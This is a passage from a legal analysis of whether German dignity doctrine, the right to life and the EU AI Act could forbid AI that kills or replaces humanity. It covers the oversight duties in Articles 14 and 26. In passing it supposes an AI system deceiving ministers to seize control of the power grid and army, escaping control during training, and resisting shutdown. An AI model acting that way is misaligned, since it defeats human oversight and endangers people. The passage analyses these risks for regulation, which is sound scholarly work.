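German legal writing on AI is more helpful on loss of control. In *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), Paul Kirchhof, another former judge of the constitutional court, argues that human control must advance together with technical progress, and that people must be able to slow down, redirect or stop every technical process they start. He holds that a doctor who uses a surgical robot must decide whether it continues, and that the law should admit self-driving cars only if people keep at least as much control over them as they have over ordinary cars.

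This would count against AI systems that nobody can switch off, even if they ruled kindly. Kirchhof bases the case for human control on people's freedom, feelings and hopes, and notes that the constitution guarantees dignity, conscience and autonomy to *each* human being. He can therefore condemn a loss of control without relying on a dignity of the species.

Kirchhof was also confident that control is possible. He wrote that the supposed rule of a machine is really the rule of a human, because humans build machines, use them and turn them off. In 2020 he described AI as a well-programmed automaton that cannot go beyond past experience, a description that no longer fits the most capable systems. His demand for control still applies to these systems and is arguably more urgent. But it does not cover the dwindling scenario, because people could keep the power to stop every machine until the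 last person died, yet never use it.

Habermas's species ethics supports a similar distinction. If AI systems made every important decision, people might well stop seeing themselves as directing their own lives, which would weaken the conditions for morality among equals. Those conditions could last as long as the people did if they freely chose to have few children and otherwise governed themselves.

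### German doctrine and the EU Charter

Roman Herzog presided over the judges who issued the 1992 order, and seven years later he became chairman of the Convention that drafted the EU Charter. He therefore knew the order's sentence about the species. But the official note to Article 1 of the Charter refers to the dignity of the human person, so his role in both does not show that the drafters meant to protect humankind.

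The Court of Justice does not have to follow German judges. The Charter's rule on common constitutional traditions does not change this, because a single sentence from one national court is hardly a common tradition, especially as its meaning is disputed even in Germany. In *Omega*, the Court of Justice let Germany apply its strict idea of dignity at home without imposing it on Britain.

German doctrine could still influence how the Charter is interpreted. A German court might refer a case about AI to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg and cite the 1992 order, and the judges might find its reasoning persuasive and adopt it. They would then have to consider the whole passage, including the statement that every person possesses dignity. The passage would give them a good argument that dignity does not depend on intelligence or achievement, so people would keep it in full even if machines surpassed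 them at everything. That would matter a great deal to people living alongside superior AI, but it would not prohibit anyone from building such AI.

German constitutional law could also conflict with EU law. The AI Act leaves member states little room to enact their own bans. However, the German constitutional court claims the power to refuse to apply EU law that violates the core of Article 1 of the Basic Law, and it invoked this power in a 2015 extradition case. If the court decided that the dignity of the species requires Germany to ban AI successors, it could in theory put that duty above the AI Act. It would first have to interpret the sentence it wrote in 1992 as giving dignity to humankind.

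## Human extinction and the right to life

The individual-rights reading already covers an AI system that kills people, so an argument from the right to life does not need humankind to have a dignity of its own. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make the most developed argument of this kind. The three law professors, who teach in Hong Kong, conclude that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument has five steps:

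1. Human rights treaties oblige states to protect people's lives, even against threats that the state did not create.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law. When serious or irreversible harm threatens, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to put off action.
3. Precaution is part of the duty to protect life, so the duty covers grave threats that nobody can yet prove.
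4. Many experts believe that AI could cause human extinction, although scientists disagree about the risk.
5. States must therefore regulate the development of AI.

Druzin and colleagues accept that human rights law does not yet bind private companies directly, so their argument is about what it obliges states to do.

### The duty to protect life

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life. Article 2 of the EU Charter contains the same right, and Article 52 of the Charter gives it at least the scope it has under the Convention, so judgments of the European Court of Human Rights also matter in EU law.

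The leading case on the first step concerns a rubbish tip in Istanbul. In May 1991 experts reported that the tip had no means of preventing a methane explosion. The city council took no urgent measures and opposed an attempt to close the site temporarily. The methane exploded in April 1993. According to Quimbee's *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*, the explosion caused a landslide of refuse that killed 39 people in a nearby slum, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız.

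In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for the deaths and described two duties. States must have laws that deter threats to life, and for dangerous activities these laws must cover "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision". When authorities know or ought to know of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people, they must also take the practical steps needed to protect them. According to a summary by InforMEA, an environmental law portal, the duty applies to any activity, "whether public or not", in which life could be at stake.

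The duty to have adequate laws fits AI fairly well, because private companies carry out the activity and a government can license and supervise them. The threat does not have to come from a human being, since the court has also applied the duty to natural disasters.

The facts in Istanbul were much simpler, though. The experts had identified how the harm would happen and who lived close enough to be hurt. Safety rules already required pipes to release the gas, and the authorities had set up the site themselves. A court considering extinction by AI would have no agreed account of how it would happen and no established way to prevent it.

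### Precaution against uncertain threats

The second and third steps are meant to bridge this gap. Precaution comes from environmental law. Its best-known formulation, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Druzin and colleagues note that states have since included precaution in treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, and infer that it now applies to dangerous technologies in general.

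Their footnotes contain much of the case against this inference. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) found in 1998 that the precautionary principle still lacked "authoritative formulation" outside environmental law. A WTO panel added in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general or customary principle. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who thinks precaution can oblige states to act, wrote in 2007 that in general international law it covers only the environment. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has since been more favourable to the principle, but its opinions of 2011 and 2024 concerned seabed mining and greenhouse gases.

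Lawyers also disagree about whether precaution requires states to act or only permits them to. James Crawford's textbook supports the weaker view, that precaution justifies regulation when the evidence is unclear. On that view, a government could cite precaution to defend a restriction on AI in a trade dispute.

EU law is more helpful on both points. In *Artegodan* (2002), the EU's General Court called precaution a general principle that also covers health and consumer safety. In *Pillbox 38* (2016), the Court of Justice wrote that legislators had to act once they learned of serious scientific information about potential risks from a new product. But in both cases companies were challenging restrictions the EU had already imposed, on slimming drugs and electronic cigarettes, and neither court ordered anyone to legislate.

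The argument may not need the second step if the right to life already requires precaution. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, has written that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody dies. However, it has expressly endorsed precaution only for environmental threats.

Druzin and colleagues also cite the Committee's decision in *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) to show that a threat need not be imminent. Torres Strait islanders had complained that rising seas would endanger them in 10 to 15 years. But the Committee found violations of other rights and not of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders, and this weakens the example. A government could make the same argument about AI until humans lose control.

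### The Swiss climate case

The Strasbourg court has come closest to addressing a threat on this scale in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, along with four individual women, complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The court held that Switzerland had violated Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life, because its climate laws had serious gaps.

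The judges did not decide whether Switzerland had also violated the right to life under Article 2. They explained that this right applies only if there is a "real and imminent" risk. In climate cases, they take this to mean a serious, genuine and "sufficiently ascertainable" threat to life that is close enough in time and place to the harm the applicant complains of. They added that Article 2 cannot operate in the abstract to protect the population from every possible harm from climate change.

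Extinction by AI would surely be serious enough, but it is much less clear that the threat is ascertainable. The judges in the climate case could rely on the UN climate panel's finding that heat already kills people and that older adults are among those most at risk, and on the targets that states had accepted under the Paris Agreement. A claimant in an AI case would have no comparable record of deaths and no agreed limit that a state had exceeded.

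### What experts and governments know

For the fourth step, Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. They also write that experts generally agree the risk of extinction is "non-zero". This claim is too weak to support a legal duty, because one could say the same of many technologies that states may freely permit. The better evidence is that many leading researchers take the danger seriously. That probably meets the 2011 law of the sea opinion's standard of "plausible indications of potential risks", but it is doubtful that it meets the Strasbourg standard.

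Critics such as the law professor John McGinnis object that the benefits of AI are certain and the risk of extinction is speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of precaution. Sunstein accepts that regulators need less evidence when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can calculate its probability. But he also wants them to choose the cheapest measures that work, which favours safety rules over a ban if the rules are enough.

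Governments can no longer easily claim that they were not warned about AI's risk to humanity. On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the UN Human Rights Council that AI could pose an existential risk to humanity (Euronews, *UN rights chief warns AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*, 2026). He called for international red lines and complained that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over the technology (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He also wanted independent verification and common safety limits (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). A week later, he wrote to states and AI developers that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change" (The New Indian Express, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, 2026).

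These were political acts. The High Commissioner cannot make binding rules, and his call for states to agree on red lines suggests he does not think they have already done so. A claimant could still use his letter to show that a government knew of the danger, much as the 1991 report showed what the Turkish authorities knew. The letter would be weaker evidence, because the 1991 report identified a specific hazard at one site.

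### How close a duty to regulate comes to a ban

Even if every step holds, it follows only that states must regulate AI, and Druzin and colleagues expressly leave open what form the regulation should take. The Strasbourg court also normally lets states choose the means. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the judges gave states little freedom over whether to aim for carbon neutrality but wide freedom over how to reach it. By analogy, a state might have to take the risk of extinction seriously but could choose between licences for large training runs, compulsory safety tests and a ban.

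An EU government could also reply that the EU already regulates advanced AI. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models lists loss of control among the risks that signatories must assess. Druzin and colleagues object that the AI Act does not directly confront the risk of extinction. Their objection may be a good reason to strengthen the Act, but a claimant would have to convince a court that the existing rules are inadequate, which is harder than showing that there are none.

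The duty would come closest to a ban if it reversed the burden of proof, as Druzin and colleagues favour. Developers would then have to understand a system's possible harms, including any threat of extinction, before marketing it. This would keep superintelligence off the market until somebody could meet that requirement, but it would come too late if the danger arises during training. Druzin and colleagues concede that this version of precaution lacks sufficient international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice refused to infer such a reversal from a treaty between Argentina and Uruguay in a dispute over pulp mills.

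### Who could sue

The Convention does not allow an *actio popularis*, a claim that someone brings in the public interest without being personally affected. This was the main problem for the four individual women in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. The judges accepted that older women are especially vulnerable to heat, but required each applicant to show intense exposure and a pressing need for individual protection. They reasoned that if everyone at risk could sue, the condition would exclude virtually nobody. None of the four women met both requirements.

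The association succeeded because the judges applied a different test to it. An association must be lawfully established, work to defend the human rights of its members or other affected people, and genuinely represent people who face specific threats. It does not have to show that any of these people could have sued alone. The judges justified this partly by the need to share the burdens of climate change fairly between generations.

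An association of people worried about AI could try to use the same test, but the judges developed it for climate change. They also ruled out abstract complaints about a general decline in living conditions. The Swiss women belonged to a group more likely than others to die from heat, whereas extinction threatens everyone equally. The association would first have to use the remedies available in national courts, and then bring its complaint against a state rather than the EU, which has not joined the Convention.

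Foreign laboratories are a further difficulty, since many of the leading ones are American or Chinese. Druzin and colleagues argue that a state is responsible for threats to life abroad that originate in its territory, citing the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights has taken a narrower view. In *Duarte Agostinho*, decided on the same day as the Swiss case, it refused to hear young Portuguese applicants' complaints against 32 other countries because the applicants were not within those countries' jurisdiction. A French citizen could therefore complain that France had failed to protect people in France, but probably not that Germany had failed to control a German laboratory.

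It is even harder for private individuals to challenge EU legislation directly in the EU courts. The treaty requires the law to be of "individual concern" to them. Under the *Plaumann* test, from a 1963 case, they must show that the law affects them because of something that distinguishes them from everyone else. *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation* contrasts this approach with that of the European Court of Human Rights and considers whether the Swiss case should change the EU test.

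Families from the EU, Kenya and Fiji who worked in farming or tourism failed this test when they and a Swedish youth association challenged the EU's 2018 climate laws. The General Court rejected their claim in 2019 (ClientEarth, *The General Court of the EU rejects the people climate case*, 2019), and the Court of Justice upheld that decision in *Armando Carvalho and Others v Parliament and Council* (2021). The families argued that climate change affects each person differently, but the judges did not accept that this made the laws of individual concern to them. A claimant who feared extinction by AI would be in a worse position, because extinction would affect everyone in the same way.

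An action against the EU for failing to legislate would not avoid the problem. Individuals can bring one only if an EU institution should have adopted a measure addressed to them, or one that would concern them directly and individually. A member state need not show individual concern, but it would still have to identify a duty the EU had breached.

### Routes through national courts

Someone who cannot challenge an EU law directly can sometimes challenge a national decision based on it. If a national authority approved an AI system under the AI Act, for example, a claimant with standing in the national court could argue that the Act itself violates the right to life. That court could then ask the Court of Justice whether the Act is valid. This route requires a national decision to challenge, so it is little help when the complaint is that nobody has regulated AI at all.

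Claimants can also sue their own state for failing to protect them. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order in the *Urgenda* case that required the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The court relied on the rights to life and private life in the Convention, and held that a risk can be "immediate" even if the harm is decades away. *Urgenda* is the best precedent for the argument from the right to life, because a foundation brought the claim and the threat concerned a whole population. A similar order on AI would have to respect the AI Act, so a court could not simply make the government ban systems that comply with it.

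German judges took a different route in a 2021 climate order. Young people and others challenged a law that set emission limits up to 2030. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the argument that the state had failed in its duty to protect life and health, but found that the law violated the complainants' freedom. The law allowed so many emissions before 2030 that the state would later have to impose drastic cuts, which would restrict freedom because almost everything people do causes emissions. The fact that the same burden threatened millions of others did not defeat the complainants' claim.

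One could argue in the same way that if governments let companies race to build superintelligence now, people will later lose most of their freedom, either to AI systems or to emergency measures against them. This argument would not require showing that anyone will die. However, the German judges could estimate the later burden from a carbon budget, and the Basic Law already required the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations. There is no such budget for AI, and no constitutional clause about keeping control of AI.

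### How far the right to life reaches

The right to life fits the killing scenario best. Unlike an argument from dignity, it does not require showing that the developer treated people as mere objects. It also covers a disaster that kills a million people, which a theory that protects only the species does not. A court could find that a state should regulate a technology that could kill on that scale without being convinced of the risk of extinction.

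The right to life covers loss of control over AI only where it endangers lives. Druzin and colleagues distinguish an uncontrollable AI system with hostile goals from one that continues to serve human welfare. They accept that the second would strip humankind of much of its agency, but do not consider it catastrophic. People living under such a system might be healthier and live longer than they do now, so they could not complain of a violation of their right to life. They would have to rely on freedom, privacy or democratic rights instead. Rules against the lethal kind of AI would probably still protect human control, because nobody can tell beforehand which kind an uncontrollable system will be.

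The right to life would not apply if AI replaced humanity peacefully, without killing anyone. In its 2021 climate order, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the state has duties towards future generations, but that people not yet born have no rights that anyone can enforce for them.

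## The human-centric purpose clause and recitals of the EU AI Act

Unlike an argument from the right to life, the AI Act doesn't require that anyone's life be in danger. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes it as "product safety legislation at heart". Companies must meet its requirements before they sell certain AI systems, whether or not anyone has complained. The Act also contains some of the EU's broadest statements about what AI is for, including that it should be human-centric and serve people as a tool. A system meant to take humanity's place seems to contradict that purpose.

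### The wording of Article 1 and the recitals

Under Article 1(1), the Act's purpose is to improve the internal market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and supporting innovation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text. Promoting the uptake of one kind of AI means encouraging people to use it, which is different from banning every other kind.

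Recital 1 largely repeats Article 1. Recital 6 best supports reading the Act as a bar on AI displacing humanity, because it calls human-centricity a "prerequisite" and describes AI as "a tool for people" that should ultimately improve human well-being. Recital 8 connects the "European human-centric approach" with the EU's ambition to be a global leader in secure, trustworthy and ethical AI. Recital 27 summarises ethics guidelines under which AI should respect human dignity and work in a way that humans can appropriately control and oversee.

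Recital 28 is the only one of the five that calls for prohibitions. It states that people can misuse AI for manipulation, exploitation and social control, and that the law should prohibit these practices because they contradict EU values, including respect for human dignity. The recital addresses people using AI against other people, but does not mention the danger of a system that pursues its own goals and is no longer anyone's tool.

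### What "human-centric" meant in 2019

The phrase came into the Act from a High-Level Expert Group that the European Commission appointed in 2018 to write ethics guidelines. Earlier that year, the Commission had adopted an AI strategy, partly to build public trust and partly to give Europe a competitive edge. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final version in April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust.

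The law firm Faegre Drinker (2019) reported that the "human-centric" approach in the draft guidelines emphasised the goal of increasing human well-being. Recital 6 of the Act has almost the same wording. The fuller definition in the glossary of the final guidelines describes a human-centric approach as one that keeps human values central to how people develop, use and monitor AI, by ensuring respect for fundamental rights. It bases those rights on human dignity and the unique moral status of the human being, and also mentions the flourishing of future generations.

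A defender of the prohibitive reading could use this definition to argue that companies are not obviously allowed to replace beings with a unique moral status, and that future generations cannot flourish if there are none. But the glossary's method for being human-centric is to respect fundamental rights, which belong to individuals.

The guidelines were also voluntary. Smuha, a legal scholar in Leuven, recalls that the EU did not plan any new AI regulation when the Commission set up the group. The Commission used "human-centric" in the title of a 2019 policy paper, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*. That paper, excerpted in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2019)168* (2019), reports that stakeholders welcomed the guidelines as concrete guidance for developers, suppliers and users. So the term began in advice on how to build AI well, and legislators later copied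 it into a statute. Under Recital 27, the group's seven principles are still non-binding, and developers should apply them "when possible".

### The legal force of a purpose clause and a recital

Article 1 is part of the binding text, but it imposes no obligations. A court can use it to choose between two possible meanings of another article, but it would have to consider all of the purposes in Article 1, and two of them, the internal market and innovation, may well favour the developer.

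A company does not seem able to infringe Article 1, because the article states what the regulation is for. The 2026 amendments nonetheless give those who read it as a legal bar one new argument. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises many of the most capable systems, can now fine the companies it supervises for infringing "any applicable provision" of the Act. Article 1 is a provision, so on this argument a company that builds a successor to humanity might infringe it.

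Recitals are weaker still, as the Court of Justice has held in two cases about farming. In *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), Swedish prosecutors had charged three people over inseminating cows with semen from Belgian Blue bulls. An EU directive required member states to let farmers use semen from bulls that another state had accepted. The Swedish court asked whether the directive's preamble, which contains its recitals, nevertheless allowed national exceptions. According to the Court's summary on Lexploria, a legal research site, it did not, because a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from a law's actual provisions.

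The second case resembles the argument about AI more closely. A German company exported cheese to Yugoslavia in 1990 and received an EU export refund. Five years later the customs office demanded the money back because the cheese was for further processing. One recital stated that the EU calculated its cheese refunds for products "intended for direct consumption", and the German court asked whether this excluded the company's cheese. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), the Court of Justice held that it did not, because a recital cannot justify departing from the articles or interpreting them "in a manner clearly contrary to their wording". The company could qualify for the refund if its cheese matched one of the product codes in the regulation.

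Someone who cites recital 6 against a successor system is relying, much as that customs office would have had to, on an exclusion that appears only in the preamble. Under the rule, recitals can still help interpret an article whose wording is open. In *Brüstle*, for example, the Court relied on the patent directive's preamble when it defined "human embryo" broadly. Recital 6 could therefore influence the meaning of a vague word in the AI Act, but only if the word is in an article that applies to the system.

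### Is a successor a tool for people?

Under the prohibitive reading, the Act forbids AI systems meant to replace people, because AI should be a tool for people and such systems are not tools for people.

The second step is convincing for an AI system that kills its users or takes control away from them, but less so for peaceful replacement. An AI companion is a tool for its user and may well increase that user's well-being. If millions of people prefer such companions to having families, each companion can satisfy recital 6 while the population shrinks. The recital refers to "people" and "human well-being" but does not require that there always be people.

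The conclusion does not follow even in the easier cases. "Should" in a recital expresses what the legislators wanted, and they then had to choose how to achieve it. They chose to ban a few practices, regulate high-risk systems, require transparency from some others and add duties for general-purpose models. Smuha notes that a system outside all these categories faces no new requirements. This structure would make little sense if recital 6 banned every system that is not a tool for people, because the legislators would have left an eleventh and much larger ban off their list.

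### The ten prohibited practices

Article 5 begins "The following AI practices shall be prohibited", without the "in particular" that leaves the Charter's list of biomedical prohibitions open. The Commission can update the list of high-risk uses by itself, but only legislators can add to Article 5. A company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and courts have good reason not to extend such penalties to conduct the text does not describe.

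Seven of the ten bans are nowhere near displacement:

- making realistic sexual images or recordings of identifiable people without their consent (added in 2026);
- making child sexual abuse material (added in 2026);
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality;
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras;
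- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation;
- identifying people live in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions.

The ban on social scoring comes slightly closer to barring AI from displacing humanity. It covers systems that rate people by their behaviour or personality, if the score leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. An AI system that governed a country by ranking its citizens would break this rule, but it could comply by ending the ranking and continue to govern.

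The ban on manipulation is the best candidate. It applies when an AI system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to a person or group. If an AI system lied to ministers about its abilities so that they would hand over control of the power grid and the army, it would clearly be using deception to get a decision they would otherwise have refused to make.

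Whether losing control counts as "significant harm" is uncertain. Recital 29 mentions harm to physical health, psychological health and financial interests, but only as examples. It adds that harms may accumulate over time and that the provider need not have intended them. A court may use a recital to interpret wording this open, and recital 6 would support including the loss of human control. So the Act probably forbids supplying or using a system that takes power by deceiving people in this way, but it would not forbid one that gains the same power because it governs better and voters honestly prefer it.

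A neighbouring ban protects people made vulnerable by their age, disability, or social or economic situation. It might apply to an AI companion that exploits lonely pensioners and leaves them isolated or poor. It would be much harder to apply to a healthy 30-year-old who likes the companion and decides not to have children. A court would be very unlikely to consider that decision a significant harm to the person who made it, even if it adds to the decline of humanity.

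Both bans concern how an AI system influences people. No entry in Article 5 covers displacement itself, which is a result that AI systems could bring about by force, by persuasion or by being cheaper than human workers.

### What the 2026 additions show

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the two newest bans. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, traces them to the negotiating positions that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament adopted in March 2026. "Nudification" apps had become widespread by then.

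The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) describe such images as a severe risk to the victims' human dignity and refer to an "urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition". They cite Article 1 of the Charter among the rights that justify restricting freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business.

This history counts against the prohibitive reading. Fake sexual images degrade identifiable people, which makes them a much clearer violation of dignity than the replacement of humankind. Yet the legislators used dignity as a reason to write a ban on the apps, rather than assuming that the Charter or the AI Act's human-centric purpose already banned them. The inference is not conclusive, since according to the recitals the legislators also wanted to give companies clarity and accepted that the same conduct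 may break other laws. But if protecting dignity required an express rule here, it is difficult to see why dignity would bar a successor system without one.

### Research, defence and other exemptions

Even a suitable prohibition in Article 5 would miss much of the danger, because Article 5 bans only placing systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. Under the 2026 recitals, the new bans likewise "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images. This is reasonable for image generators, since an unreleased model harms few people, but a system capable of escaping human control might do so before its developer releases it.

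Article 2(8) also excludes development before release from the Act, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, including their output. A laboratory could therefore use an AI system to design a more capable one, and then use that one to design the next. As long as scientific research remained the sole purpose, neither the systems nor their designs would come under the Act. A commercial laboratory might struggle to show that its purpose is purely scientific, but a university or foundation could do so more easily.

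Recital 25 justifies these exclusions by the need to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. It adds that researchers should follow recognised ethical standards "in any event". Because this sentence is in a recital, it creates no duty, even if, as a defender of the prohibitive reading might argue, no recognised standard allows research into replacing humanity. Paragraph 8 itself does require developers to follow other applicable EU law, so a ban elsewhere in that law would still bind them. The Charter would be the obvious source of such a ban, but relying on it raises the difficulties with Article 1 again.

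Paragraph 3 excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even by a private company. Recital 24 justifies this on the grounds that member states are responsible for national security and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The exclusion leaves a large gap in the Act's coverage of the killing scenario, because military systems may be the ones with direct access to weapons. If someone also uses such a system for a civilian purpose, the Act applies to that use.

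The Act also has territorial limits. It covers foreign companies if they offer their systems or models in the EU or if people use a system's output there. It does not cover a laboratory abroad that keeps its successor system out of the EU, although displacement would still affect people there.

### How the list can grow

Under Article 112, the Commission must assess once a year, until at least August 2029, whether the list of prohibited practices needs amending, and report its findings to the Parliament and the Council (Springlex, *Article 112 Evaluation and review*). The requirement does not specify which dangers the Commission must examine, and the Commission could satisfy it by concluding that no new ban is necessary.

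Still, Article 112 gives supporters of a ban a regular occasion to make their case. The 2026 additions also suggest that the Commission does not have to propose the ban itself. The Commission had proposed changes to the AI Act for other reasons, and the Parliament and the Council added bans of their own. In *One of Us*, by contrast, the citizens' initiative failed because nobody could make the Commission propose a law.

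The new provisions could even serve as a model for a rule on displacement. A provider breaks them if the system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden images, or if making them is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent. The first test would easily cover a company that openly intends to replace humanity. The second would be harder to adapt, because inspectors can repeatedly ask an image generator for a nude picture and count how often it complies, but nobody can reproduce the end of human control. The rule would have to name warning signs that inspectors can test for, such as a system's attempts to stop people from switching it off. It would also have to apply during training, which the present bans do not.

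### A model announced as humanity's successor

Suppose a company in Paris announces that it intends its next general-purpose model to be humanity's successor. The company will train the model, use it internally and then sell access across the EU.

| Moment | Rules that apply | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | None | It may continue. |
| Research and training | Article 2(8) excludes most of this work, though the Commission considers that duties for general-purpose models begin with pre-training. | It must notify the Commission if it expects to pass the computing threshold. |
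| Internal use | Article 5 and other rules for AI systems, if this counts as putting the system into service | It must avoid the ten prohibited practices. |
| Release in the EU | Articles 53 and 55 on general-purpose models | It must document the model, comply with copyright law, summarise the training data, and assess and reduce systemic risks. |
| Use by customers | Articles 5 and 50 | It must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, and customers must avoid the prohibited practices. |

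The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026, as the law firm Cooley explains. None of these duties depends on a model being described as a "successor", so a rival that trained an equally capable model and sold it as an office assistant would have the same duties.

The announcement could matter later, because the Act determines an AI system's "intended purpose" partly from the provider's promotional materials and statements. But a purpose has legal consequences only if the Act provides for them. The Act lists screening job applicants as a high-risk use, but does not list replacing humanity. If the company offered its successor to employers for recruitment, that use would eventually subject the system to the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight.

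The company's main difficulty would be the duty to reduce systemic risks. The Act defines these risks to include reasonably foreseeable negative effects on "the society as a whole", one of the few binding phrases in the Act that do not refer to individuals. The AI Office could quote the announcement as evidence that the company foresaw such effects. But the duty is to manage a risk, and it would apply equally if the company had said nothing and the AI Office had found the evidence in its own tests.

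### Is the phrase empty, or too centred on humans?

The small effect of "human-centric" would not surprise some critics. The Act now defines 70 terms, including "risk" and "floating-point operation", but not this one. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, publicly attacked the group's 2019 guidelines as deliberately vague. He had helped to draft "red lines" for the group, including one against AI that people can no longer understand and control, but the published guidelines contain none. If Metzinger's account is right, the group that gave the EU this phrase considered a ban on uncontrollable AI and rejected it.

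A vague purpose can arguably still help courts interpret the Act, but the prohibitive reading needs much more than an aid to interpretation. Legislators cannot foresee every product, and knowing that AI should serve people helps a court decide what "significant harm" means. Recital 27 also gives "human-centric" some content by requiring that humans be able to control AI.

The opposite complaint is that the phrase is too centred on humans. It seems to leave out animals, and it might also leave out AI systems if they came to have interests. The Act's purposes include environmental protection, which partly addresses this complaint. A law can also put people first without denying that other beings matter.

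The text contrasts AI that benefits people with AI that harms them. It does not rank humans above all other beings, and it does not address a future in which humans and AI systems compete for the same place. If the complaint were right and the law did rank humans that way, the prohibitive reading would be stronger, since such a law might well forbid creating their replacements.

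## Human oversight duties in the EU AI Act

Recital 27 only recommends that people be able to control AI, but some articles of the AI Act make human control a duty. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can supervise and stop them. Other rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce risks to society, including the risk of losing control of a model. A defender of the prohibitive reading could argue that these duties are the first parts of a general rule that humans must stay in charge.

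### What Article 14 requires

An AI system is high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as recruitment, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a machine. Article 14 does not apply to other systems, however capable they are.

The current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must also suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

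The provider must enable the people who oversee the system to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

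These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". A system that closes a gas valve within milliseconds would be useless if someone had to approve each closure, so its overseer might only be able to switch it off.

Article 14 gives people the power to intervene, but it does not require them to use that power or to make the decisions themselves. Nothing in it stops a bank from letting an AI system decide every loan application, as long as a trained employee can follow what the system does, reverse its decisions and turn it off.

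The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is the only case in which Article 14 requires people to confirm a result before the deployer acts on it. However, EU or national law can drop the check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider it disproportionate.

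### The deployer's duty and the postponed dates

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, since a stop button achieves little if nobody competent is watching. Authority matters because an employee who risks dismissal for overruling the system cannot really oversee it. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows the same wording in the text as amended in July 2026.

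Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think using it as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. However, they remain free to organise their own staff, and Article 26 sets no minimum number of overseers. One person could be responsible for hundreds of systems, as long as the deployer can argue that this person has enough support.

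None of these duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone systems under Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The Commission had wanted to link the delay to readiness for the new rules, but the legislators chose fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

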